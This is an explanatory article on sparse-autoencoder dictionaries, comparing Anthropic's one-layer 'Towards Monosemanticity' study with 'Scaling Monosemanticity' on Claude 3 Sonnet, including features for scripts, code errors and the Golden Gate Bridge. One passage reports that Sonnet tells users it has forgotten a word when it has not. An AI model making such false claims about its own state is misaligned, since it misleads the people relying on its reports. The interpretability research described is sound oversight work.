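# From token-in-context features to abstract features in language-model dictionaries

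## Sparse dictionaries and the two studies compared

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. At each point in a text, it rebuilds that activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, called the dictionary. A feature is one of these directions together with a number for how strongly it is present. Researchers hope that a person can tell what a feature stands for by reading the passages where it is active, which is often hard to do with the network's raw activity.

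Two studies from the AI company Anthropic, which share many authors, are the usual reference points for the method. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied it to a tiny one-layer language model and produced dictionaries with many features for particular words, scripts and text formats. Less than eight months later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's commercial models, and reported features that respond to the same person, place or idea across languages and even in images. The question is how much of that difference comes from the model, how much from where in the model the researchers looked, and how much from the dictionaries themselves and the choice of which features to show.

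### Inside a transformer

Both models are transformers, which process text as tokens. A token is an item from a fixed vocabulary. It can be a common word such as "the", a fragment of a rarer word, a punctuation mark, or sometimes only part of a character. Many Arabic letters, for example, take two tokens each in the one-layer model. Given a sequence of tokens, the model outputs a probability for each vocabulary item being the next token. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

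At each token position, the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, called the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the token, and each layer adds to it in two steps. First, attention adds information from earlier positions, so the vector at "bank" can include information from "river" a few words before. Then the MLP, or feed-forward block, which is made up of neurons, processes each position separately. In the one-layer model, each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and sets it to zero if it is negative, an operation called ReLU. The result is the neuron's activation. The neuron then multiplies its own fixed vector by the activation and adds the product to the residual stream. Because both steps only add to the residual stream, at any depth it is the sum of the token's initial encoding and the output of every layer so far.

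What such a vector can contain depends heavily on the model's depth. In a one-layer model, attention runs once and can use only the encodings of the tokens at earlier positions. The MLP then combines the information at each position, and its output feeds directly into the prediction. Halfway through a deep model, attention has run many times over vectors to which earlier layers had already added information, and many layers remain before the next-token prediction.

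### Why the neurons looked unreadable

The obvious way to study an MLP, looking at what activates each neuron, worked badly in the one-layer model. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One author scored neurons and dictionary features on a scale that ran to 14, without knowing which was which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the rater could not form a guess.

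Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are called polysemantic, and the leading explanation for them in 2023 was superposition. According to this hypothesis, a model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, spread over many neurons. This works as long as few features are active at once. For example, Arabic script and DNA sequences hardly ever appear in the same passage, so their directions can overlap slightly with almost no interference. But each neuron then contributes to many directions, so it responds to unrelated features.

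Superposition may not be the only cause of polysemantic neurons, and Bricken and colleagues themselves gave a small example of one that arises without it. Suppose that four equally common situations each call for a different next token, and that the model has one neuron, either on or off. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the model predicts that case perfectly and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron is polysemantic and fires in two unrelated situations, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, for a lower loss of ln 2, about 0.7.

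Work from 2026 has gone further and questioned how unreadable neurons are. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoder features. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive and negative activations of a neuron, counted separately) in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main function. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons write into the residual stream instead of what activates them. They found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Researchers disagree about how far this goes. A reply by inneratom-ai (2026), *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, counts how many neurons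 each of 23 open models must keep at each token to leave its predictions nearly unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% to 21.5% as models get larger, but the number needed rises about twentyfold.

These results weaken the case that researchers need a dictionary to interpret a model. They do not explain why one dictionary contains features for "the" in mathematics and another contains features for the Golden Gate Bridge. The neuron scores are also hard to compare, because the median score of 0 came from a one-layer model with 512 neurons, while the newer figures came from much larger models and better tools.

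### The autoencoder

Let $\mathbf{x}$ be the vector of activations at one token. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, computes an activation for every feature $i$:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

Because of the ReLU, most features come out at exactly zero. A feature "fires" on a token when its activation is above zero. The second half, the decoder, gives each feature a direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ and adds up the directions of the features that fired:

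$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Training sets the weights $\mathbf{w}_i$, the directions $\mathbf{d}_i$ and the offsets $b_i$ and $\mathbf{b}$ so as to make the following loss small on average:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\left[\lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\lVert \mathbf{d}_i\rVert_2\right]$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, grows in proportion to each feature's activation, so a feature stays at zero unless activating it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. The loss does not measure whether the features make sense to a person, so the researchers assess that after training.

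Templeton and colleagues used this form. The penalty includes the length of $\mathbf{d}_i$ because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking all the activations and stretching the directions to match, without making anything sparser. The 2023 version fixed every direction at length 1, so its penalty was the sum of the activations. It also subtracted $\mathbf{b}$ from the input before encoding.

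When there are more features than dimensions, many combinations can rebuild the same vector, and requiring sparsity narrows them down. Finding the best sparse combination exactly is a very hard computational problem, and a single linear step followed by a ReLU only approximates the solution. Bricken and colleagues preferred this weaker method partly because an autoencoder of this kind is about as powerful as an MLP layer, whereas a stronger algorithm might recover features that the model itself cannot use.

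In both studies, the dictionaries reconstruct the activations imperfectly, so some of the model's activity is missing from the features. Replacing the one-layer model's MLP activations with the main dictionary's output preserved 79% of the MLP's contribution to predicting text, and the largest dictionary preserved 94.5%. In Sonnet, the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. The two studies used different measures, so their percentages can't be compared directly.

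Dictionary size is the number of features that the autoencoder can hold. Dividing it by the dimension of $\mathbf{x}$ gives the expansion factor. The main 2023 dictionary had 4,096 features for 512 neurons, an expansion factor of 8. Features that never fire are called dead, and the rest are alive. To reduce the number of dead features, the 2023 team paused training four times, found the features that had not fired in the last 12,500 steps, and reset them towards inputs that the autoencoder was reconstructing poorly. In the end, 168 of the 4,096 features did not fire on any of 100 million examples.

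Dead features were a much bigger problem in Sonnet. Judged on a sample of 10 million tokens, about 2% of features were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. The largest therefore had about 12 million alive features out of 34 million. It was nominally eight times as large as the middle dictionary but had only a little over four times as many alive features.

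### Letting a language model read the features

Nobody can inspect millions of features by hand, so both teams used automated interpretability, a method that researchers at OpenAI had introduced in 2023. A language model describes a feature, then uses the description to predict where the feature fires. In the one-layer study, Claude 2 saw 49 short passages for each feature, with the activation at each token on a scale from 0 to 9, and wrote a brief explanation. In a fresh session, given only the explanation, it predicted the activations in 60 other passages. The score was the correlation between predicted and true activations. Claude also used the explanation to guess which tokens the feature makes more likely to come next. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for random guessing.

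A high score shows that a short description predicts when a feature fires. It does not measure whether the feature is abstract, and if anything the method favours features that are not. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their model, which destroys whatever it had learned, and trained a dictionary on the shuffled model. Its features had a higher median activation score than those from the intact model. Many of the shuffled model's features fired on only one vocabulary item, which is the easiest kind of feature to describe.

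Templeton and colleagues ran the same procedure with the stronger Claude 3 Opus on 100 random features and 100 random neurons, and the features again did better. In 2023 the team had checked features for Arabic script or DNA against the characters in the text, but no such check exists for a topic like neuroscience. They therefore had Opus rate, from 0 to 3, how well the text on which a feature fired matched the feature's description. This tests whether the concept is present when the feature fires. They found it hard to measure whether the feature fires whenever the concept is present, and for the Golden Gate Bridge feature they only did a spot check, using the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages.

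In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) have since trained language models to describe a whole activation vector in words, without using a dictionary. Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely and towards work that is more immediately useful for safety, according to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*.

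### What changed between the studies

The autoencoders in the two studies are close relatives. Most of the rest is different.

| | Bricken and colleagues | Templeton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Published | October 2023 | May 2024 (on arXiv in May 2026) |
| Model | One-layer transformer built for the study | Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model |
| Model size | 512 MLP neurons, residual stream of dimension 128 | Undisclosed |
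| Input to the model | Text | Text and images |
| Model's training data | The Pile, 100 billion tokens | Anthropic's own mixture |
| Fine-tuning | None | Fine-tuned as an assistant |
| Activations decomposed | MLP neurons of the only layer | Residual stream at the middle layer |
| Dictionary's training data | Activations on The Pile | Activations on text only, without assistant dialogues |
| Dictionary size | 512 to 131,072 | 1,048,576; 4,194,304; 33,554,432 |
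| Expansion factor | 1 to 256 | Undisclosed |
| Dead features | 4% in the main dictionary | About 2%, 35% and 65% |

Each team had practical reasons for its choices. A one-layer model probably has fewer features to find, so small dictionaries that take little compute to train might cover most of them. The effect of each feature on the next token is also close to linear and therefore easy to calculate. The Pile is a public collection of text, so others can repeat the work, though it is heavily weighted towards scientific writing. In Sonnet, the residual stream took less compute to work with than the MLP because it has fewer dimensions. It also contains features that several earlier layers may have built jointly. Templeton and colleagues chose the middle layer partly because they expected to find abstract features there, which they then reported finding.

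The features the two studies present as examples are not comparable samples either. In 2023 the team chose four for close study (Arabic script, Hebrew script, DNA and base64, a way of writing binary data as text) because simple rules about characters could verify them, and called the selection cherry-picked. In 2024 they began with features that had straightforward descriptions, then looked in computer code for features that would show real understanding.

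According to *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the features of 2023 "reflected a very shallow knowledge of the world" because the model had one layer, and more depth was to be expected from a model as large and sophisticated as Sonnet. This explanation is plausible, but neither study could test it. All three Sonnet dictionaries come from the same layer of the same model, and all the main dictionaries of 2023 come from one-layer models that differ only in their random starting point. Of the differences in the table, dictionary size is the only one that both studies varied while keeping the model and layer fixed, and their ranges do not overlap. Separating the other explanations would require experiments that change one thing at a time, such as the layer within a single model, or the size of the model with the same kind of dictionary.

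## Features tied to tokens and text formats in the one-layer model

Many of the one-layer model's features depend on the current token, on the kind of text around it, or on both. A single-token feature fires on one vocabulary item, whatever surrounds it. Bricken and colleagues found one in their small dictionaries that fires on every "P" that forms the first token of a word, as in "Pattern". A context feature fires on most tokens of one kind of text, such as DNA sequences or base64, and rarely on anything else. A token-in-context feature fires on a particular token only within a particular kind of text. One such feature fires on "the" in mathematical writing, and another fires on the "less than" sign in HTML, where it opens a tag.

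Real features fit these definitions only roughly. The feature for "the" in mathematics also fires, more weakly, on words like "this" and "special". The team's working test for single-token features is also rough. A feature passes if the same token has the highest activation in each of 20 passages from the top of the feature's activation range. A feature for "the" in mathematics could pass too, because the test includes no passages where "the" occurs but the feature is off.

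### The Arabic-script feature

One of the most detailed case studies concerns a feature for Arabic script in the main dictionary. The script is easy to recognise automatically because Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, keeps Arabic letters in blocks of their own. Bricken and colleagues gave every token a score for how strongly the text up to that point indicates Arabic script:

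$$\log\frac{P(s\mid\text{Arabic})}{P(s)} = \log\frac{P(\text{Arabic}\mid s)}{P(\text{Arabic})}$$

Here $s$ is a stretch of text that ends at the token, and the team used the stretch with the highest score. The two sides are equal by Bayes' rule. The team set $P(\text{Arabic}\mid s)$ to 1 if every character in $s$ lies in an Arabic block, and to $10^{-10}$ otherwise. For a token that is only part of a letter, they used the share of its occurrences that are in Arabic script.

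Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens in the training data, but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires. This share rises with activation strength, from 25% among the weakest activations, still nearly 200 times the base rate, to 98% above an activation of 5. The weak activations on other text have several possible explanations. The rule counts spaces and punctuation as non-Arabic, even in the middle of an Arabic sentence. The model is very weak and may sometimes get the script wrong. The dictionary may also be too small, so that features it has no room for appear as weak activations of the features it does have. The team did not establish which explanation matters most. Strong activations influence the output more, because in a one-layer model a feature's effect on the prediction is roughly proportional to its activation.

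The feature also misses some Arabic text. In a random sample of passages, it failed to fire on five occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", and a different feature fired in exactly those places. When a letter takes two tokens, the main feature usually fires only on the last one, and a third feature fires on the first. Even for a context as simple as a script, features tied to particular tokens cover part of the text. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the feature's activation and the rule is 0.74. Firing on other text and missing Arabic both lower this figure.

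To find out what the feature does to the output, the team followed its direction through the rest of the model. The model gives each vocabulary item a raw score, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Feature $i$ adds approximately $f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_i$ to the logits, where

$$\mathbf{v}_i = \mathbf{d}_i\, W_{\text{down}}\, \pi L\, W_{\text{unembed}}$$

The matrix $W_{\text{down}}$ holds the vectors that the neurons add to the residual stream, $\pi L$ approximates a normalisation step, and $W_{\text{unembed}}$ turns the residual stream into logits. For the Arabic feature, most entries of $\mathbf{v}_i$ cluster around zero, but a small, separate group of tokens has large positive entries. These tokens are Arabic characters or the first halves of Arabic letters.

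Experiments on the running model agreed with this calculation. When the team set the feature to zero throughout a passage, the model's predictions of Arabic tokens got worse. In the examples they show, the only predictions that improved were of punctuation that Arabic shares with other scripts, such as the full stop. They also gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, which have an obvious continuation, and held the feature at its highest observed activation. The model produced Arabic text instead. The autoencoder was trained only on the MLP activations, so these effects on the model's output are separate evidence that the model uses the feature.

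No single neuron matches the Arabic-script feature. The neuron whose activations correlate best with it responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part. The feature's direction is spread over many neurons, 27 of which have coefficients with an absolute value of at least 0.1. The team's second one-layer model has a feature whose activations correlate with this one at 0.91. The feature is therefore real in several useful senses, but it is shallow because it responds to the script shared by Arabic, Farsi and Urdu rather than to what a text is about.

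### DNA and base64

The DNA feature fires on long strings of the capital letters A, C, G and T, and it is the only feature in the main dictionary for such strings. The rule for identifying DNA treats it as a random sequence of the four letters and is always applied to two or more tokens together, because a token like "CAT" also occurs elsewhere. The rule's correlation with the feature is 0.8, and in nearly all of the disagreements that Bricken and colleagues examined, the feature was firing on DNA that the rule had missed. For example, the rule misses DNA written with a space between triplets, as in "TGG AGT". The feature also fires on the punctuation in "5'-TCT", where a conventional prefix comes before the sequence, and setting the feature to zero makes the model worse at predicting the DNA that follows.

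The base64 feature looks much worse by the same measure, with a correlation of only 0.38. The team attributes this mostly to the rule, which accepts almost any random-looking string of letters and digits. Hexadecimal numbers satisfy it, for example, but they have their own feature in the dictionary. This dictionary also has three base64 features, while the smallest has only one, and one of the other two handles single digits.

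| Feature | Correlation with the rule | Correlation with the closest feature in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| DNA | 0.8 | 0.92 |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Base64 | 0.38 | 0.85 |

The four features are easier to check than a typical feature and, as the last column shows, more reproducible. Across the whole main dictionary, the median correlation with the closest feature in the second model is 0.72 (for neurons it is 0.46).

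### Why one layer favours combinations of tokens

Bricken and colleagues argue that this kind of model should have such features because of how its attention heads and MLP differ. An attention head can mostly relate only two tokens, one earlier and one current, to an output. The MLP works on everything that attention has gathered, so it can respond to a conjunction of many tokens. For example, a neuron's input might rise by 1 if the current token is "the", and by up to 1 if attention has gathered information from earlier words like "theorem" and "denominator". If the neuron's offset is −1.5, neither condition alone can bring the total above zero, but both together can, so the neuron fires on "the" in mathematical text. A context feature needs only enough evidence from the earlier tokens, whatever the current token is.

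Attention in this model uses only the encodings of individual tokens, so the evidence that a text is mathematical is close to a weighted list of the words in it. This works well for scripts, file formats and subjects with a distinctive vocabulary, but probably less well for ideas that can be expressed in entirely different words.

The number of token-in-context features still surprised the team. They found hundreds of features for "the", and similar groups for "a", "of" and the full stop. It makes sense to represent "die" separately in German and English, because it is an article in one and a verb in the other. But "the" means the same in physics as in mathematics, so a model could instead have one feature for "the" and one for each subject, and activate two at a time.

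One possibility is that the model represents the token and its context separately, and the dictionary merges each pair into one feature. The L1 penalty encourages this merging. Two features with perpendicular, unit-length directions and activations of 1 incur a penalty of 2, while a single feature pointing along their sum reconstructs the same vector with a penalty of about 1.41. The other possibility is that the model itself represents "the" in physics as a unit.

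Bricken and colleagues think that the model itself uses combined features, at least to some extent, because logits add and converting them to probabilities turns the sums into products. With separate features for the token and the context, the boost that "Lagrangian" gets after "the" in a physics text must equal the boost it gets after "the" in any text multiplied by the boost it gets anywhere in physics. A combined feature can boost the word by any amount, so the model's predictions can be sharper. This is a good argument that a model could gain from combined features, but it is weaker evidence that this model has so many of them, since the same dictionary would appear if the penalty had caused the merging.

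### Every feature is also a prediction

Because the MLP's output goes straight into the logits, each feature can be described by the text on which it fires or by the tokens it makes more likely. Bricken and colleagues call a feature viewed in the second way an "action feature", and this view explains some odd cases. The feature for "the" in mathematics raises the probability of words like "denominator" and "latter", which begin or continue a noun phrase. It also fires on "this" and "special", which makes sense because those words can come before a noun phrase too.

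Some features are extremely specific in both what they fire on and what they predict. One fires on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citation codes such as "@pone.0082392", and predicts the full stop that comes next. It fires on 0.02% of all tokens because the Pile is weighted towards scientific text. Another feature predicts the "19" in "COVID-19". In the larger dictionaries, a series of features appears to have memorised part of a stock phrase from software licences, "MERCHANTABILITY or FITNESS FOR A PARTICULAR PURPOSE".

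Features can also form chains through the text the model writes. In the smallest dictionary, one feature fires on the opening bracket of an HTML tag and predicts the tag's name. A second fires on the name and predicts the closing bracket, a third fires on the closing bracket and predicts white space, and a fourth fires on white space and predicts a new opening bracket. Together they can produce a plausible web page skeleton. Variable names such as "ARRAY_MAX_VALUE" involve a similar pair, with one feature for the capitals and another for the underscores. Tamil letters, which usually take two tokens each, are also handled by pairs of features. The features in a chain are connected through the text rather than directly inside the model. One makes a token more likely, and that token, once it is in the text, activates the next.

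This direct link to the output probably helps explain why so many of the features concern format. A larger model can use a feature from its middle layers in later computation, even if the feature carries little information about the next token. The one-layer model has no later computation, so a feature is useful only if it improves the next-token prediction, and script, format and the current token help greatly with that.

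### How common these features are

It is harder to establish whether features of this kind dominate the one-layer dictionaries. Bricken and colleagues write of the "prevalence" of context and token-in-context features and call token-in-context features one of the most common motifs, but they did not count the features of each type in any dictionary. They found over a hundred features for "the" in one dictionary, which has more than 16,384 features, so a hundred is less than 1% of the total. The blind scoring of random features doesn't settle the question either, because it measured how well a person could interpret each feature, not what type it was.

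Token features also appear in models with more than one layer. Smith (2023), in *Really Strong Features Found in Residual Stream*, trained a dictionary on the residual stream of Pythia-70M, an open model with six layers, and found more than 3,000 features. Most were for single words or combinations such as "not" and "'t". The rest included features for German, for words in title case and for the layout of posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Token features may be unevenly spread across the layers of a deeper model. According to *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026), most of those in GPT-2 Small are in the first layer.

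Nanda (2023), in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, repeated the experiment on a different one-layer model and found similar features, including one for title case and one for the phrase "and I". But more than half of the features in that dictionary belonged to a cluster that fired very rarely, and nearly all of these detected the same direction, which Nanda could not interpret. Features for recognisable tokens and formats therefore cannot have been the majority. The main dictionary of Bricken and colleagues had far fewer rarely firing features, with 292 of its 4,096 firing on less than one token in a million.

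Some of the model's features clearly represent more than tokens and text formats. Bricken and colleagues mention a feature for text about fantasy games, which no simple rule about character strings could identify. They found features for Australia, Canada, Africa, and Israel and Palestine that predict local place names where the grammar calls for them. A feature for abstract algebra and topology makes "quotient" and "subgroup" more likely after "the", and one for gravitation and field theory does the same for "gauge", "Lagrangian" and "spacetime".

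These features concern subject matter, so "shallow" does not quite describe all of them. They still fit the definitions at the start of this section, with a topic in place of a format, and the algebra feature belongs to the family of features for "the" in technical writing. The one-layer study does not report a topic feature that fires on the same subject in several languages, and the region features could work from lists of English words that tend to appear together.

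### Comparison with neurons in other models

Several of the features have counterparts among neurons that Bricken and colleagues had earlier seen in one-layer models with a different activation function, designed to make neurons easier to interpret. These included neurons for base64, hexadecimal numbers and text in capitals. Finding them in both settings suggests that these features are not just products of the autoencoder.

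CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with text, is a more demanding comparison. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) examines neurons in CLIP that respond to one subject in many forms. The news site The Decoder describes several of them in its article *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*. A neuron for Donald Trump responds to photographs, caricatures, campaign caps and the words "The Wall", and weakly to associates such as Mike Pence. Region neurons respond to the names of countries and cities, local architecture and prominent people. Among the emotion neurons, one for happiness responds to smiles and words like "joy", and one for surprise responds to widened eyes and "OMG!".

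The one-layer model has only partial equivalents of CLIP's neurons. Its region features "vaguely" resemble CLIP's, according to Bricken and colleagues. It has a feature somewhat like CLIP's Trump neuron, but its features for people are narrow. They respond to a name and predict the words that usually follow it, or predict the name itself. Bricken and colleagues found nothing clearly analogous to CLIP's emotion neurons.

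That absence fits the idea that one layer is too shallow for such features, but it is weak evidence. The team compared the features it had come across with those in earlier work and does not describe a systematic search for emotions. CLIP also differs from the one-layer model in more than depth. It was trained to match images with descriptions, which rewards a model for treating a smile and the word "joy" as the same thing. Predicting the next token in a scientific paper or a web page rewards this much less.

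## Conceptual features reported in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues describe many of the features they found in Claude 3 Sonnet as abstract. An abstract feature responds to the same meaning across different wordings, languages or media, as CLIP's neuron for Donald Trump does. Most of the evidence comes from case studies of individual features, and the team tested some features much more carefully than others.

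### The Golden Gate Bridge

One feature in the largest dictionary fires on references to the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. Nearly all of its strongest activations are on mentions of the bridge. It also fires more weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments elsewhere.

The team tested the feature on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, after deleting any English in brackets. In each sentence, the feature had the highest average activation of any in the dictionary. Shared spelling cannot explain this result. Vietnamese is the only one of these six languages that uses the Latin alphabet, and its name for the bridge translates "golden gate" instead of imitating the English sounds. The Chinese and Russian names do the same. But every sentence names the bridge,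 so the test does not show whether a description without the name would be enough to activate the feature.

The feature also fires on images of the bridge, although the team trained the dictionary only on text. The dictionary cannot have learned to connect the picture with the name, so Sonnet must already represent both partly along the same direction. This is some of the best evidence that the abstraction comes from the model and not from the dictionary's training.

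It is less clear how reliably this works, because the researchers picked their example images by hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons. Some features also fire strongly on many images, whatever they show. To exclude these, the team ignored every feature active on an image of the singer Taylor Swift. Of the rest, the bridge feature responded most strongly to an image of the bridge, followed by two features for places and phone numbers in San Francisco and one for landmarks and nature trails.

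Templeton and colleagues consider this feature relatively simple and in some ways similar to those of the one-layer model. They group it with features for brain sciences, popular tourist attractions, and transit infrastructure, the last of which fires on trains, ferries, tunnels and even wormholes. They looked for signs of deeper understanding in computer code, where correctness is usually a matter of fact.

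### Errors and functions in code

One feature in the smallest dictionary fires on a bug in a short Python function that adds two numbers called "left" and "right" but misspells the second as "rihgt". The feature also fires on the same bug in C and Scheme, so it is not specific to Python. It does not fire when "rihgt" appears in walking directions in English, so it is not a general typo detector. It also fires on two errors that contain no typo, a division by zero and an instruction to repeat a word −1 times. In samples of ordinary text, it was also active on array overflows, attempts to add text to a number, and false assertions such as "1==2".

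These comparisons are stronger evidence than a list of top examples because each rules out a simpler explanation, but there are only a few of them. The C and Scheme programs contain the same misspelt variable as the Python one, so the three programs show only one bug. Templeton and colleagues do not claim that the feature covers all errors in code, and they suspect that many other features represent particular kinds of error.

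Another feature in the same dictionary fires on the names of functions that add numbers. The team tested it on short programs that define a function called "bar" in different ways.

| What "bar" does | Does the feature fire on it? |
|---|---|
| Adds two numbers | Yes |
| Multiplies two numbers | No |
| Calls "foo", which adds | Yes |
| Calls "goo", which multiplies | No |

The name "bar" is the same in all four cases, so the feature cannot depend on the token alone. The last two programs are the most demanding because both define "foo" and "goo" and differ only in which one "bar" calls. To tell them apart, the model has to work out what "foo" and "goo" do, then use that to determine what "bar" does. The one-layer model, with its single attention step, has no obvious way to do this.

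Steering, which means holding a feature at a chosen value while the model runs, showed that both features affect Sonnet's output as well as respond to its input. With the code-error feature at three times its highest observed activation, Sonnet produced an error message for correct code. With the same feature at a large negative value, Sonnet produced the result that faulty code would have given without the bug. With the addition feature at five times its maximum, Sonnet's output described a function that multiplies 1 by 2 as returning their sum, and gave the answer as 3.

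### Inner conflict and its neighbours

The smallest dictionary also has a feature for inner conflict, which is active on passages about people facing dilemmas. The team noticed it when they asked Sonnet to forget a word. The model normally replies that it has forgotten the word, which is untrue because the word is still in the text it is processing. The inner-conflict feature was active just before this reply. When the team raised the feature to twice its maximum activation, the model gave the word and replied that it could not forget the word.

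To see which features lie near a given one, the team compared their directions by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(\mathbf{d}_i,\mathbf{d}_j) = \frac{\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_j}{\lVert\mathbf{d}_i\rVert_2\,\lVert\mathbf{d}_j\rVert_2}$$

Two features are close when their directions have a high cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The features around inner conflict vary in theme from region to region, though they don't form clean clusters. Features for balancing trade-offs are close to those for opposing principles and legal conflict, while features for emotional struggle, reluctance and guilt are some distance away. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is close to features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, a park beside the bridge, and much further from features for tourist destinations in other countries, such as the Isle of Skye.

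Features with related meanings tend to have directions that are close together, but shared wording may matter too. Most features near an immunology feature concern diseases, antibodies or vaccines. A separate group nearby concerns legal and social immunity, which is related to immunology more by wording than by subject.

The evidence for the inner-conflict feature is weaker than for the code-error feature. The team describes no test like the one with "rihgt", such as checking whether the feature fires on a story about inner conflict that avoids the usual words for it. The neighbouring features support the interpretation, but their labels also come from reading the text that activates them.

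Some other features connect a general idea with specific instances. A feature for unsafe code fires on programs with security vulnerabilities, discussions of them, and images of people bypassing security measures. A feature for software backdoors fires on images of hidden cameras and jewellery containing hidden USB drives. The evidence for these connections also relies on hand-picked images. Features for countries often fire on descriptions of the country as well as its name, and one for California fires most strongly on text after the name. In contrast, the one-layer model's features for people are tied to names.

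The code-error, addition and inner-conflict features all come from the smallest Sonnet dictionary, so finding them did not require 34 million features. That dictionary is still eight times as large as the largest one for the one-layer model.

### Simpler features in the same dictionaries

Abstract features often fire alongside simpler ones. The five most active features on the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge" are the Golden Gate Bridge feature, a feature for the word "bridge" in several languages, one for phrases containing "Golden Gate", one for "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and one for famous landmarks. The multilingual "bridge" feature is hard to classify because it responds to a particular word but also to its translations.

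The most active features are not always the ones that most affect the output. Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet a short text in which John says that he wants to be alone, followed by "John feels". To find which features lead the model to prefer "sad" to "happy" as the next word, they set each active feature to zero in turn. The two with the largest effect were a feature for wanting to be alone and a feature for sadness. Leaving aside features for the start of the text, the first was also the most active on average, but the sadness feature was less active than features for "be" in phrases like "want to be" and for the word "alone".

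The difference was larger when the model had to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Features for California and the Los Angeles Lakers were among the five with the most influence on the answer, but ranked only 97th and 70th by activation. Templeton and colleagues call this example somewhat cherry-picked. With some other prompts, the influential features mainly represented the output or low-level details of the input.

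The dictionaries also contain many features for format. Some fire on a particular position in a list, whether the items are numbers, letters or names. These features generalize across content, but they follow layout rather than meaning. Others fire on elements of Python syntax, and together they resemble the syntax highlighting in a code editor. Some of the Python features also fire on Java, a related language, but not on Haskell, a more distant one. The team suspects that more abstract code features span more programming languages, but had found only one concrete example, the code-error feature.

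### Why the examples are not a typical sample

Templeton and colleagues chose the middle layer expecting abstract features, based on some earlier evidence. Members of the team had described dictionaries for an eight-layer model in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). Features in its last layer resembled those of the one-layer model, and layers 4 to 6 seemed to hold the most high-level features, though nobody had counted them carefully. The same update mentions multilingual features in models with billions of parameters, including one for the concept of uniqueness.

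Multilingual features may also be more common in some layers than in others. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports that features shared by 9 to 15 languages cluster in the early to middle layers of Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta, while features for a single language are mostly in the middle to late layers. A dictionary from the middle of Sonnet can therefore show that the model has abstract features, but it provides little evidence of how typical they are of the whole model.

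The team's search method also favoured abstract features. The features that responded most strongly to a prompt were often for syntax, punctuation or specific words, so the researchers often used several prompts on the same topic and kept only the features active on all of them. They also tended to discard features active on contrasting prompts. This is a sensible way to find a feature for deception among millions of others, but it filters out the kind of feature that was prominent in the one-layer study.

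Random samples could have corrected for this, but the team used them to study other properties, such as interpretability. For 82% of a random sample of features from the smallest dictionary, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation with the feature above 0.3. These results suggest that the typical feature is easier to describe than a neuron and is not just a copy of one, but they do not show what share of the features are abstract.

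### A different yardstick

Rules about characters worked for identifying Arabic script and DNA, but they cannot identify errors in code or references to a bridge. The string "rihgt" can be a bug or a harmless typo depending on where it appears, and a reference to the Golden Gate Bridge can use almost any characters, or none if it is a picture.

Templeton and colleagues therefore relied on ratings by Claude 3 Opus, which used this scale:

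| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The feature is irrelevant to the whole passage |
| 1 | It is only vaguely related, or related to a distant part of the passage |
| 2 | It is loosely related to the highlighted text, or related to text nearby |
| 3 | It cleanly identifies the highlighted text |

In "Scaling Monosemanticity", Claude 3 Opus rated how well the text matched the feature's description for about 1,000 activations of each of four features: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. Opus rated the strongest activations highly consistent with the descriptions, and weaker activations matched less well. All four features are easy to describe, so the scores are weak evidence about harder cases such as inner conflict.

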